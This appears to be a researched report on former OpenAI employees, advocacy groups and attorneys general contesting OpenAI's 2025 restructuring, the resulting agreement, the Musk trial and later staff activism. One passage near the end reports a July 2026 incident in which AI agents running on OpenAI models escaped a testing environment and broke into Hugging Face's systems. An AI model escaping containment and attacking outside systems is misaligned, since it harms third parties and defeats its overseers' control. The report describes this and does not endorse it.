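Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer were the main authors, according to Obsolete. Hedley is a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left an AI policy job at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Gandhi was political director of Encode. Whitmer ran Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and had been one of the lawyers on Encode's December brief in Musk's case.

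Ten of the signers had worked at OpenAI: Hedley, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sastry, Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Some reports counted nine, leaving out Hedley. Five of the ten had also joined the court brief. Lessig signed the letter under his own name. The other signers included Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

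The argument began with OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, and the writers quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying the same in 2019. A competitive advantage for OpenAI therefore could not justify the restructuring by itself. OpenAI would have to show that humanity was better off if OpenAI, rather than a rival, built AGI first. The writers thought OpenAI's record made that hard to believe. The nonprofit's duty to the public was, in their view, what most distinguished OpenAI from its rivals, and OpenAI now wanted to remove that duty.

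They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. They argued from this that OpenAI's directors could not give up control at any price. A large endowment for health care and education would be good, they said, but it would not make AGI safe. They compared giving up control to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

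The writers also cited a precedent for stopping such a sale. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to prevent a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The court considered even a premium price inadequate, because so few trusts control a company like that. Neither Delaware nor California had to follow a case from another state about a different kind of charity, but it showed that an attorney general could intervene even when the charity would be well paid.

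Obsolete's reporter was sympathetic to the letter but thought some price might be high enough to justify giving up control of OpenAI. OpenAI is only one company, the reporter argued, and others could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. An independent nonprofit with $150 billion to spend on lobbying for binding safeguards might do more for the mission than one that controlled OpenAI. This objection is serious in principle, but it didn't help OpenAI much because the company hadn't proposed such an arrangement.

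The writers had a stronger argument when they asked why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler capital structure and were unfamiliar with its profit caps, but a company can change how it divides profits without changing who governs it. OpenAI also said its board could not "directly consider" investors' interests. The writers answered that the board could already consider them whenever doing so served the mission, so the change would only let it favor investors at the mission's expense.

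They sometimes overstated their case. For example, they wrote that OpenAI had "reneged" on its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety, but the promise was too vague for anyone to be sure of that.

### What they asked for

One of the signers' two main requests was for the attorneys general to investigate, and they suggested 13 sets of questions. One set was about what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. The signers also wanted to know whether investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring, whether any director would receive shares, and who would own AGI if OpenAI built it.

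They also asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring in its planned form and to preserve the existing safeguards. They wrote that this would not be enough, because the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They wanted a board with its own staff and budget, prompt information from management and a majority of members with no financial interest in the business. They also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

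These last requests were an indirect response to November 2023, when the directors fired Altman but had to reinstate him. The alumni were asking the attorneys general to create a board that could enforce such a decision.

### Why the letter was separate from Musk's case

Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer asked the attorneys general to act independently of Musk's lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, but enforcing a charity's purpose is part of an attorney general's job. An attorney general could also act before the restructuring happened, without having to prove that OpenAI had promised Musk anything.

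Bonta had also just refused to let Musk sue in California's name. His office noted that Musk seemed to have personal and financial interests in OpenAI's assets through xAI. A letter that looked like part of Musk's campaign would have risked the same refusal. Obsolete also pointed out that both attorneys general were elected Democrats and that Musk had become very unpopular with their party.

Hinton, one of the signers, said in a statement that he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk."

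The letter also differed from a petition that more than 50 California nonprofit leaders had sent to Bonta earlier in April. The petition focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it was giving up, while *Not for Private Gain* argued that the nonprofit should not sell it.

OpenAI answered the letter much as it had answered the brief. A spokesperson told Goldman that "our nonprofit will be strengthened" and again mentioned Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work." Markov, who had joined the brief, did work at Anthropic, but the group pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter did. OpenAI seems to have reused the line without checking the new list of names.

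### OpenAI changes its plan

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a "large shareholder." Bret Taylor, the chairman, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general.

OpenAI also confirmed that it would drop the caps on investors' profits. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did with many companies in the field. All shareholders would own ordinary stock.

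OpenAI's announcement that the nonprofit would control the company was its first public concession on the structure itself, but it left out the details needed to judge how much OpenAI had conceded. It did not settle what the nonprofit could make the company do. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, called the size of the nonprofit's stake "suspiciously unspecified." Obsolete reported that SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really ..." SoftBank had $10 billion that depended on the restructuring, and it would surely have objected if it had expected the nonprofit to overrule commercial decisions often.

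Hedley and Whitmer, who had written most of the earlier letter with Gandhi, replied on May 12. Three others signed the reply, but Gandhi did not. Hedley was the only former OpenAI employee among the five signers. The other nine alumni did not sign, so the reply is not evidence of what they thought of the new plan.

In this *Not for Private Gain* follow-up they said they were encouraged, and then explained how the nonprofit could keep formal control and still lose most of its power:

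- OpenAI's existing business had an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the two unless its founding certificate gives them a different duty.
- The nonprofit managed the existing business through a company it wholly owned. As a controlling shareholder it could elect directors, and perhaps dismiss them, but could not run the company.
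- The attorneys general could supervise only the nonprofit's board. If that board had less power over the business, they would too.

They argued that the power to dismiss directors would not solve the problem. If the directors decided that their legal duty required them to put profit first on some question, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty and might have to make the same decision. The writers therefore wanted the certificate to state that the mission came before shareholders' interests. They also wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit's board, including the power to dismiss executives and directors, or some other form of independent enforcement.

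### OpenAI's letter to Bonta

On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a 13-page letter to Bonta, which Obsolete obtained. The lawyers were replying to the California nonprofits, but they mentioned Musk nearly twenty times. They wrote that the company's "most powerful detractors" had spread a false story about it to advance their own commercial interests.

The *Not for Private Gain* group responded in a statement that it was independent of OpenAI's other critics. It said that none of its signers worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. The group could say this because the letter was separate from the lawsuit. The 12 people who had signed the brief could not have said that none of them worked for a competitor, because Markov worked at Anthropic.

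The lawyers settled one open question by confirming that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the new company's directors. Whitmer welcomed this but called it "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had. The group's main worry was that those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, and the lawyers conceded that they would.

They justified the restructuring partly by the need for money, writing that many potential investors had declined because of OpenAI's governance. Obsolete said this contradicted a report that one recent funding round had more willing investors than it needed. Both could be true, since a round can fill even after some investors say no.

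The lawyers also said there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had backed Altman in November 2023 only for money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter called this "a blatant lie" in a message to Obsolete. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the person wrote. The person added that many signers had not really trusted Altman but did not want the company to die. This is firsthand evidence for the financial motive, though it comes from one anonymous person. It also supports what Campbell later said about wanting to save OpenAI.

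The same person said Altman loyalists dominated the current board. If so, keeping the nonprofit in control would make little difference until it had new directors.

### How much the alumni achieved

OpenAI credited civic leaders and the two attorneys general with the change of plan. It did not mention former employees or Musk, but it was unlikely to credit Musk while it was in two legal fights with him.

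The attorneys general were the most important influence, because they could block the deal. They were also looking into it well before the alumni wrote to them. Jennings had said publicly that her office was investigating, and Bonta's was reported in January to be doing the same. OpenAI announced the change on May 5, 18 days after the letter arrived. That is a short time to redesign its structure and negotiate with two states, so OpenAI was probably already considering the change when the alumni wrote.

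A Financial Times report from February 2025 makes this more likely. The newspaper reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the new company, partly to fend off a takeover by Musk, and Hedley and Whitmer cited the report in their own follow-up. If so, Musk's bid had already given OpenAI's leaders a selfish reason to keep power with a friendly nonprofit, apart from anything critics said about the mission. Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure, since the judge had allowed his main claims to proceed four days before the announcement.

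The California nonprofits were also applying pressure, and "civic leaders" fits them at least as well as it fits the former employees. The former employees therefore can't take sole credit for the May decision, and the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have decided differently without them.

The alumni and their allies are more likely to have influenced what critics and officials looked at next. The California nonprofits had focused on price and Musk on promises made to him, while the alumni and their allies focused on who would have a legal duty to put the mission first. That was the main question left after May 5. They also gave the attorneys general a list of specific terms to ask for.

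In October 2025 Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead after getting 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan. The table adds the May version to this comparison.

| Safeguard under the 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Not by default | Only on safety and security |
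| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | No | Not by default | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Caps on investors' profits | Reportedly dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Majority of directors independent | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | Not by default | No |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer rival | Not stated | Not stated | Kept with the Charter, but not in the founding certificate |

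Two results resemble what the group had asked for in May. The founding certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security. The nonprofit can also dismiss those directors, although shareholders can too with a two-thirds vote. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop the release of a model. But at first, all except one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supposed to supervise themselves.

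The resemblance is only moderate evidence of the signers' influence. Lawyers who supervise charities would probably have thought of putting the mission first on their own, and by May 15 OpenAI had already conceded the power to dismiss directors. The signers did not win the two demands that would have cost investors the most, on profit caps and the ownership of AGI.

Hedley, Whitmer and two colleagues judged that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission but was much better than the original plan. They thanked the California nonprofits, former OpenAI employees and the attorneys general's staff for the improvement, but did not estimate how much each had contributed.

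## The advocacy groups that worked with the alumni, and OpenAI's response

In 2024 the alumni relied mostly on Lessig and on each other. To fight the restructuring in 2025, they also needed charity lawyers, researchers who could track OpenAI's promises, and people California's attorney general would listen to. Several small advocacy groups provided this help. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of them and subpoenaed them.

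### What each group supplied

Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did much of the legal drafting, working with Page Hedley, an alumnus and lawyer. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. It had three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, both worked on the restructuring. Calvin also campaigned for SB 53, the California AI safety law, so Encode had two separate disputes with OpenAI.

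Tyler Whitmer founded LASST and was one of its lawyers, along with Vivian Dong and later Ben Rashkovich. Most of the alumni were researchers or policy staff. They could describe what OpenAI had told its employees, but they needed lawyers to turn their complaints into terms that an attorney general could enforce.

Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, supplied research and publicity. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee.

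EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 California charities, foundations and labor groups. The San Francisco Foundation helps lead it, and Orson Aguilar of the nonprofit LatinoProsperity was a co-chair in 2025. Its members had been writing to Attorney General Rob Bonta about the restructuring before they adopted the name that summer. Because Bonta is an elected official, local charities and unions could put pressure on him in ways that a few AI researchers could not.

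Psst.org, AIWI and the National Whistleblower Center help people who are deciding whether to disclose something. None of the three is named as an organizer of the joint report or the joint letter that the other groups produced in 2025. Their help matters most to people with confidential information to reveal, while the campaign against the restructuring relied mainly on public documents.

### "The OpenAI Files"

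On June 18, 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Field writes in *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* that Johnston had been collecting public information about the company for about a year and had spent the last month on the report.

The two groups covered OpenAI's exit agreements, safety commitments they said it had broken, its habit of putting product launches first, and directors' possible conflicts of interest. They wanted OpenAI to keep the caps on investors' profits, keep its mission ahead of profit, and accept stronger oversight.

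In their press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the groups counted more than 200 sources, "including testimonies from dozens of ex-employees." The sources were mostly lawsuits, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. Most of the testimonies were therefore probably statements that former employees had already made elsewhere, although the press release could give the impression that dozens of people had come forward.

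The report is a convenient index to the case against OpenAI, but it adds little independent evidence. An allegation that Johnston collected from one newspaper still has only one source. The report was still useful to other critics such as Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, who cited its page on directors' conflicts in November 2025 when they questioned whether OpenAI's board was really independent.

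### The August 2025 letter

*Not for Private Gain*, the Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI organized an open letter to OpenAI and published it on August 4. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 signers, including nine "former OpenAI team members," dozens of nonprofits and more than 50 professors. The signers also included Lessig, Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

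They wrote that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom," according to Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. In May, OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would stay in control but had left out most of the terms. The signers asked about seven of them:

1. whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission first
2. whether the nonprofit would lose its power over the business
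3. whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially
4. whether profits above the caps would still go to humanity
5. whether OpenAI would commercialize AGI
6. whether it would keep the promises in its Charter
7. what the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its company contained

In the spring, the California charities had focused on price, while Hedley's group had focused on control. The organizers may have chosen a list of questions because both could sign it without settling that difference.

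Al-Sibai named two signers who had been at OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Helen Toner. Hilton, a former employee, had already signed the Right to Warn letter and both of the April 2025 documents. Toner had been a director, not an employee, and it is unclear whether Encode counted her among the nine.

OpenAI answered some of the questions in October through the terms of the restructuring, for example by dropping the profit caps. It said less about how the nonprofit would use its remaining powers. In November, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the document that defined the safety committee's authority and to explain how it would carry out the Charter's promise to help a safer rival.

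### Where the groups' money came from

Obsolete reported that Encode gets funding from the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization, but did not give an amount. The journalist who wrote the report had a residency at the Omidyar Network and mentioned the grant as a possible conflict of interest. In 2022, the journalist was also a media consultant for Longview Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Hedley later worked on AI policy.

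These links show that some of the campaigners, their funders and a sympathetic reporter belonged to the same small circle, but they are not evidence that either funder directed the campaign. Hedley had left Longview before the letter to the attorneys general came out, and Hedley's former job there doesn't show that Longview paid for the letter.

OpenAI was thus right that a billionaire's philanthropy supported one of its critics. But it had Musk in mind, and Encode and the Midas Project both denied that he funded them.

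### The subpoenas

Each side in a lawsuit can use subpoenas to demand evidence from outsiders. In its litigation with Musk, OpenAI used them to seek documents from at least seven nonprofits, according to Field. On the evening of August 19, 2025, a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with subpoenas for him and the Midas Project. That month, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode.

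Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. Instead, he wrote, OpenAI "asked for what was, practically speaking, a list" of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. He wrote in an account, which thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, that the company also asked for messages with former OpenAI employees.

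Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on." He said subpoenas were a normal part of any lawsuit and that having a deputy deliver them was standard procedure. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when anyone asked who funded them.

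OpenAI had a reasonable argument for subpoenaing Encode, which had voluntarily entered the lawsuit on Musk's side. Anyone in a lawsuit might want to know whether the other side is paying its supporters. But that argument doesn't explain why OpenAI also subpoenaed groups such as the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said its subpoena came after it led a petition to Bonta, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

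The breadth of the requests is also hard to justify. OpenAI could have found out whether Musk was paying a group by asking about its donors. Messages about a state bill had little to do with Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken its promises to him. The demand for contacts with former employees could have exposed people who had talked to the groups privately, some of whom still had confidentiality obligations to OpenAI. That demand suggests OpenAI thought the groups and the alumni were cooperating, but it is not evidence that they were secretly doing so.

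Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics and weaken SB 53. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this might have exempted OpenAI from important requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Both were probably describing the same proposal, which would have weakened the law if the other rules were looser than California's.

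Encode formally replied that it had no money from Musk and would not hand over documents. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman in October. That refusal means outsiders mostly have to take Encode's word about its funding. But OpenAI had a greater duty to support its suspicion, and it had offered little evidence that Musk or other rich competitors were paying these groups. One of the groups replied that it had said Musk ran xAI "so horridly" that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison."

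Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas hurt the smaller groups. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about its subpoena. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, though he also praised OpenAI's safety research.

Toner and several former employees publicly criticized the company's tactics. So did Joshua Achiam, who then led its Mission Alignment team. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he didn't want the company to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." Achiam had not always sided with the alumni, having opposed part of the Right to Warn proposal in 2024.

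### The October 2025 agreement

On October 27, 2025, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted his conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained nearly the same terms. OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company. It controls the company through separate Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. But the foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares, and nearly all of those directors also sat on the company's board.

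The agreement gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

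OpenAI also promised to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. Senior people at the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. He can bring disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

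EyesOnOpenAI praised Bonta for listening but still worried about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation of its assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. Catherine Bracy, a coalition member who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, later claimed more credit in an article whose headline began "We got California to intervene."

That headline probably goes too far. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, since about spring 2024. In 2025, the coalition began calling on him to investigate, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition may well have influenced what he asked for, but by his account he was already looking into OpenAI.

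### Checking whether OpenAI kept its promises

The groups kept watching OpenAI after the agreement. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the board's conflicts of interest. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, possibly in violation of SB 53 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

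The most careful check came that month from LASST and Encode, in a review that Not For Private Gain (2026) published. Whitmer, Dong, Calvin and two colleagues went through 20 commitments one by one:

| Their verdict | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

They did not accuse OpenAI of clearly breaking any of them. Many of the verdicts were "presumed" because outsiders could check so little. The regular meetings with the attorneys general are not public, nor is the contract that gives the safety committee its powers.

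The reviewers worried most about an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents running on its models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argued that OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, which made them doubt that its directors were putting the mission first on safety. But they did not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier problems. Kolter had testified in May that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, so it did not simply approve whatever OpenAI proposed.

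A harsher assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, appeared in October 2026. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly produced it. The report card cites a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publisher's own and quotes a line about the board that nearly matches the coalition's description of the letter it sent that month. It also refers to Not For Private Gain as an outside group, so it was apparently not a joint project with the alumni's closest partners. There is no clear sign that alumni took part.

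The report card said OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent." The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at the company, in September, about six weeks before the deadline. That left nine of the foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

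Even the minimum is debatable, because the agreement refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit. This could mean that someone already on both boards in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and that a new appointment would not be enough. Both groups of critics read the phrase more generously.

The writers were less careful in their claims about safety. They said that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but OpenAI broke up the first two on their list, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. They also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. LASST and Encode found no public change to the mission since then, but both claims can be true because they cover different periods. On the whole, the September review is a better guide to whether OpenAI kept the agreement.

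On November 15, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He also named the foundation as a defendant, but his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are not specific to charities. The suit shows that Bonta was willing to take OpenAI to court, but it is only weak evidence that the 2025 agreement gave him the means to do so.

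### Who led whom

The alumni's campaign began in 2024 with the exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter. The advocacy groups did not create it, and their part in it varied by project.

| Date | Work | Produced by | Part played by former OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter to the attorneys general | Hedley, Encode and LASST | Hedley co-wrote it; ten signed, including Hedley |
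| June 2025 | "The OpenAI Files" | Midas Project and Tech Oversight Project | Source material |
| August 2025 | Letter to OpenAI | Lead authors of *Not for Private Gain*, Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI | Nine signed |
| November 2025 | Review of the restructuring | Hedley, LASST and Encode | Hedley co-wrote it |
| September 2026 | Review of compliance | LASST and Encode | None signed |
| October 2026 | Report card | Almost certainly EyesOnOpenAI | None known |

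Encode and LASST were the alumni's partners in 2025, mainly because of Hedley, who was a former employee and one of the writers. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project worked more independently. They brought what alumni had already said to a wider audience, but there is no evidence that alumni directed them. EyesOnOpenAI was an ally with its own priorities and would have had reason to fight over the charity's assets even if no former employee had spoken up.

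By late 2026 the groups had taken over monitoring the agreement. Hedley's name is missing from the September review, and no one has publicly explained why. The absence doesn't necessarily mean there was a falling-out, since checking OpenAI's compliance required legal skills and persistence more than memories of working there, and Hedley had left the company in 2018.

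## The Musk trial, organized current staff and the dismissals of 2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell as a witness. She was one of the 12 former employees whose brief the judge had turned down a year earlier.

### What former employees told the jury

Campbell testified on May 7 that OpenAI's mission had attracted her to the company, and that while she was there its focus shifted from research toward commercial products. When OpenAI closed her AGI Readiness team in late 2024, she could have looked for another role there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did such work, Piedmont Exedra reported.

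According to the same report, Campbell learned in late 2024 that the Superalignment team would close too. OpenAI had already dissolved that team in May 2024, so she or the reporter probably conflated the two events.

On cross-examination, a defense lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, like those Microsoft supplied to OpenAI. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Her answer makes sense if the mission is to see that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, but it is much less convincing if OpenAI has to build AGI itself, as the company's leaders have usually understood the mission.

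Campbell is the only one of the alumni known to have testified. The jury also heard from Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, former employees who had been more senior, but neither had signed the alumni's letters or joined their brief. Murati's evidence about safety was more specific than Campbell's. In a video deposition played on May 6, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

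When Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman, they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack his credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This could explain why Musk sued, but it doesn't address Murati's testimony.

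Musk also hired David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits and a former dean of Columbia Law School. Schizer said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and lying about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. He charged $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. One of Microsoft's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied only that it could have had more money. The alumni had argued in 2025 that no price could make up for losing control, so they would probably have answered differently.

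### What the jury decided

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and they concluded that he had known about the alleged conduct for longer than that when he sued in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

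The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's lawyers denied. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion if Musk had won, and he had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

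OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor," but the finding was about whether Musk had sued in time, so it can't confirm that. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised an appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

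The trial put sworn testimony about Altman and OpenAI's safety work on the public record, but it ended without a ruling on the question the alumni cared about most, which was whether OpenAI was bound by what it had told its staff about nonprofit control. Musk lost because he missed the deadline for his own claims, so his defeat doesn't settle that question.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, current OpenAI employees were pressuring the company more visibly than former ones. On July 28, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that their companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. "Pacing the Frontier" also said that no company or country could safely slow down alone. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology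 and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi described the employees' open letter as a request to prepare for coordination later. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

On the first day the statement had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had the most with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 within a day. By October, the number of signers from OpenAI had reached 394.

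Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the staff had grown braver, because employees who signed the 2026 statement were publicly agreeing with their bosses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed it. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

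The Decoder pointed out that the signers didn't all agree with each other either. The statement is good evidence that hundreds of OpenAI employees took the dangers of automated AI research seriously and were willing to act together, but not that they opposed the company's management.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024, signed the statement as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. There is no sign that the alumni who had written to the attorneys general organized the statement. It came from employees of AI companies, so it was not clearly open to alumni who had left the industry.

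### Staff donations against Brockman's

The disagreement with management was clearer in political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. As a super PAC, it could raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The Brockmans had given half the money by the end of June 2026.

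One of the committee's targets was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York and had championed a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $6 million against him through a related committee. Some of Brockman's employees were meanwhile paying for the other side. Mission Local went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found these donations by OpenAI staff:

| Recipient | Amount | Donors at OpenAI |
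|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance, which spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores | $205,000 | 2 |
| Dream NYC, a committee supporting Bores | $200,000 | 1 |
| Bores's own campaign | $86,000 | 16 |
| The congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 | $93,000 | 17 |

These add up to $584,000. About two-thirds came from the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. He had spent four years at OpenAI working on ways to reduce the harm AI might do to society. He told WIRED he was worried that this research would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held companies accountable, and said deciding to donate was easy.

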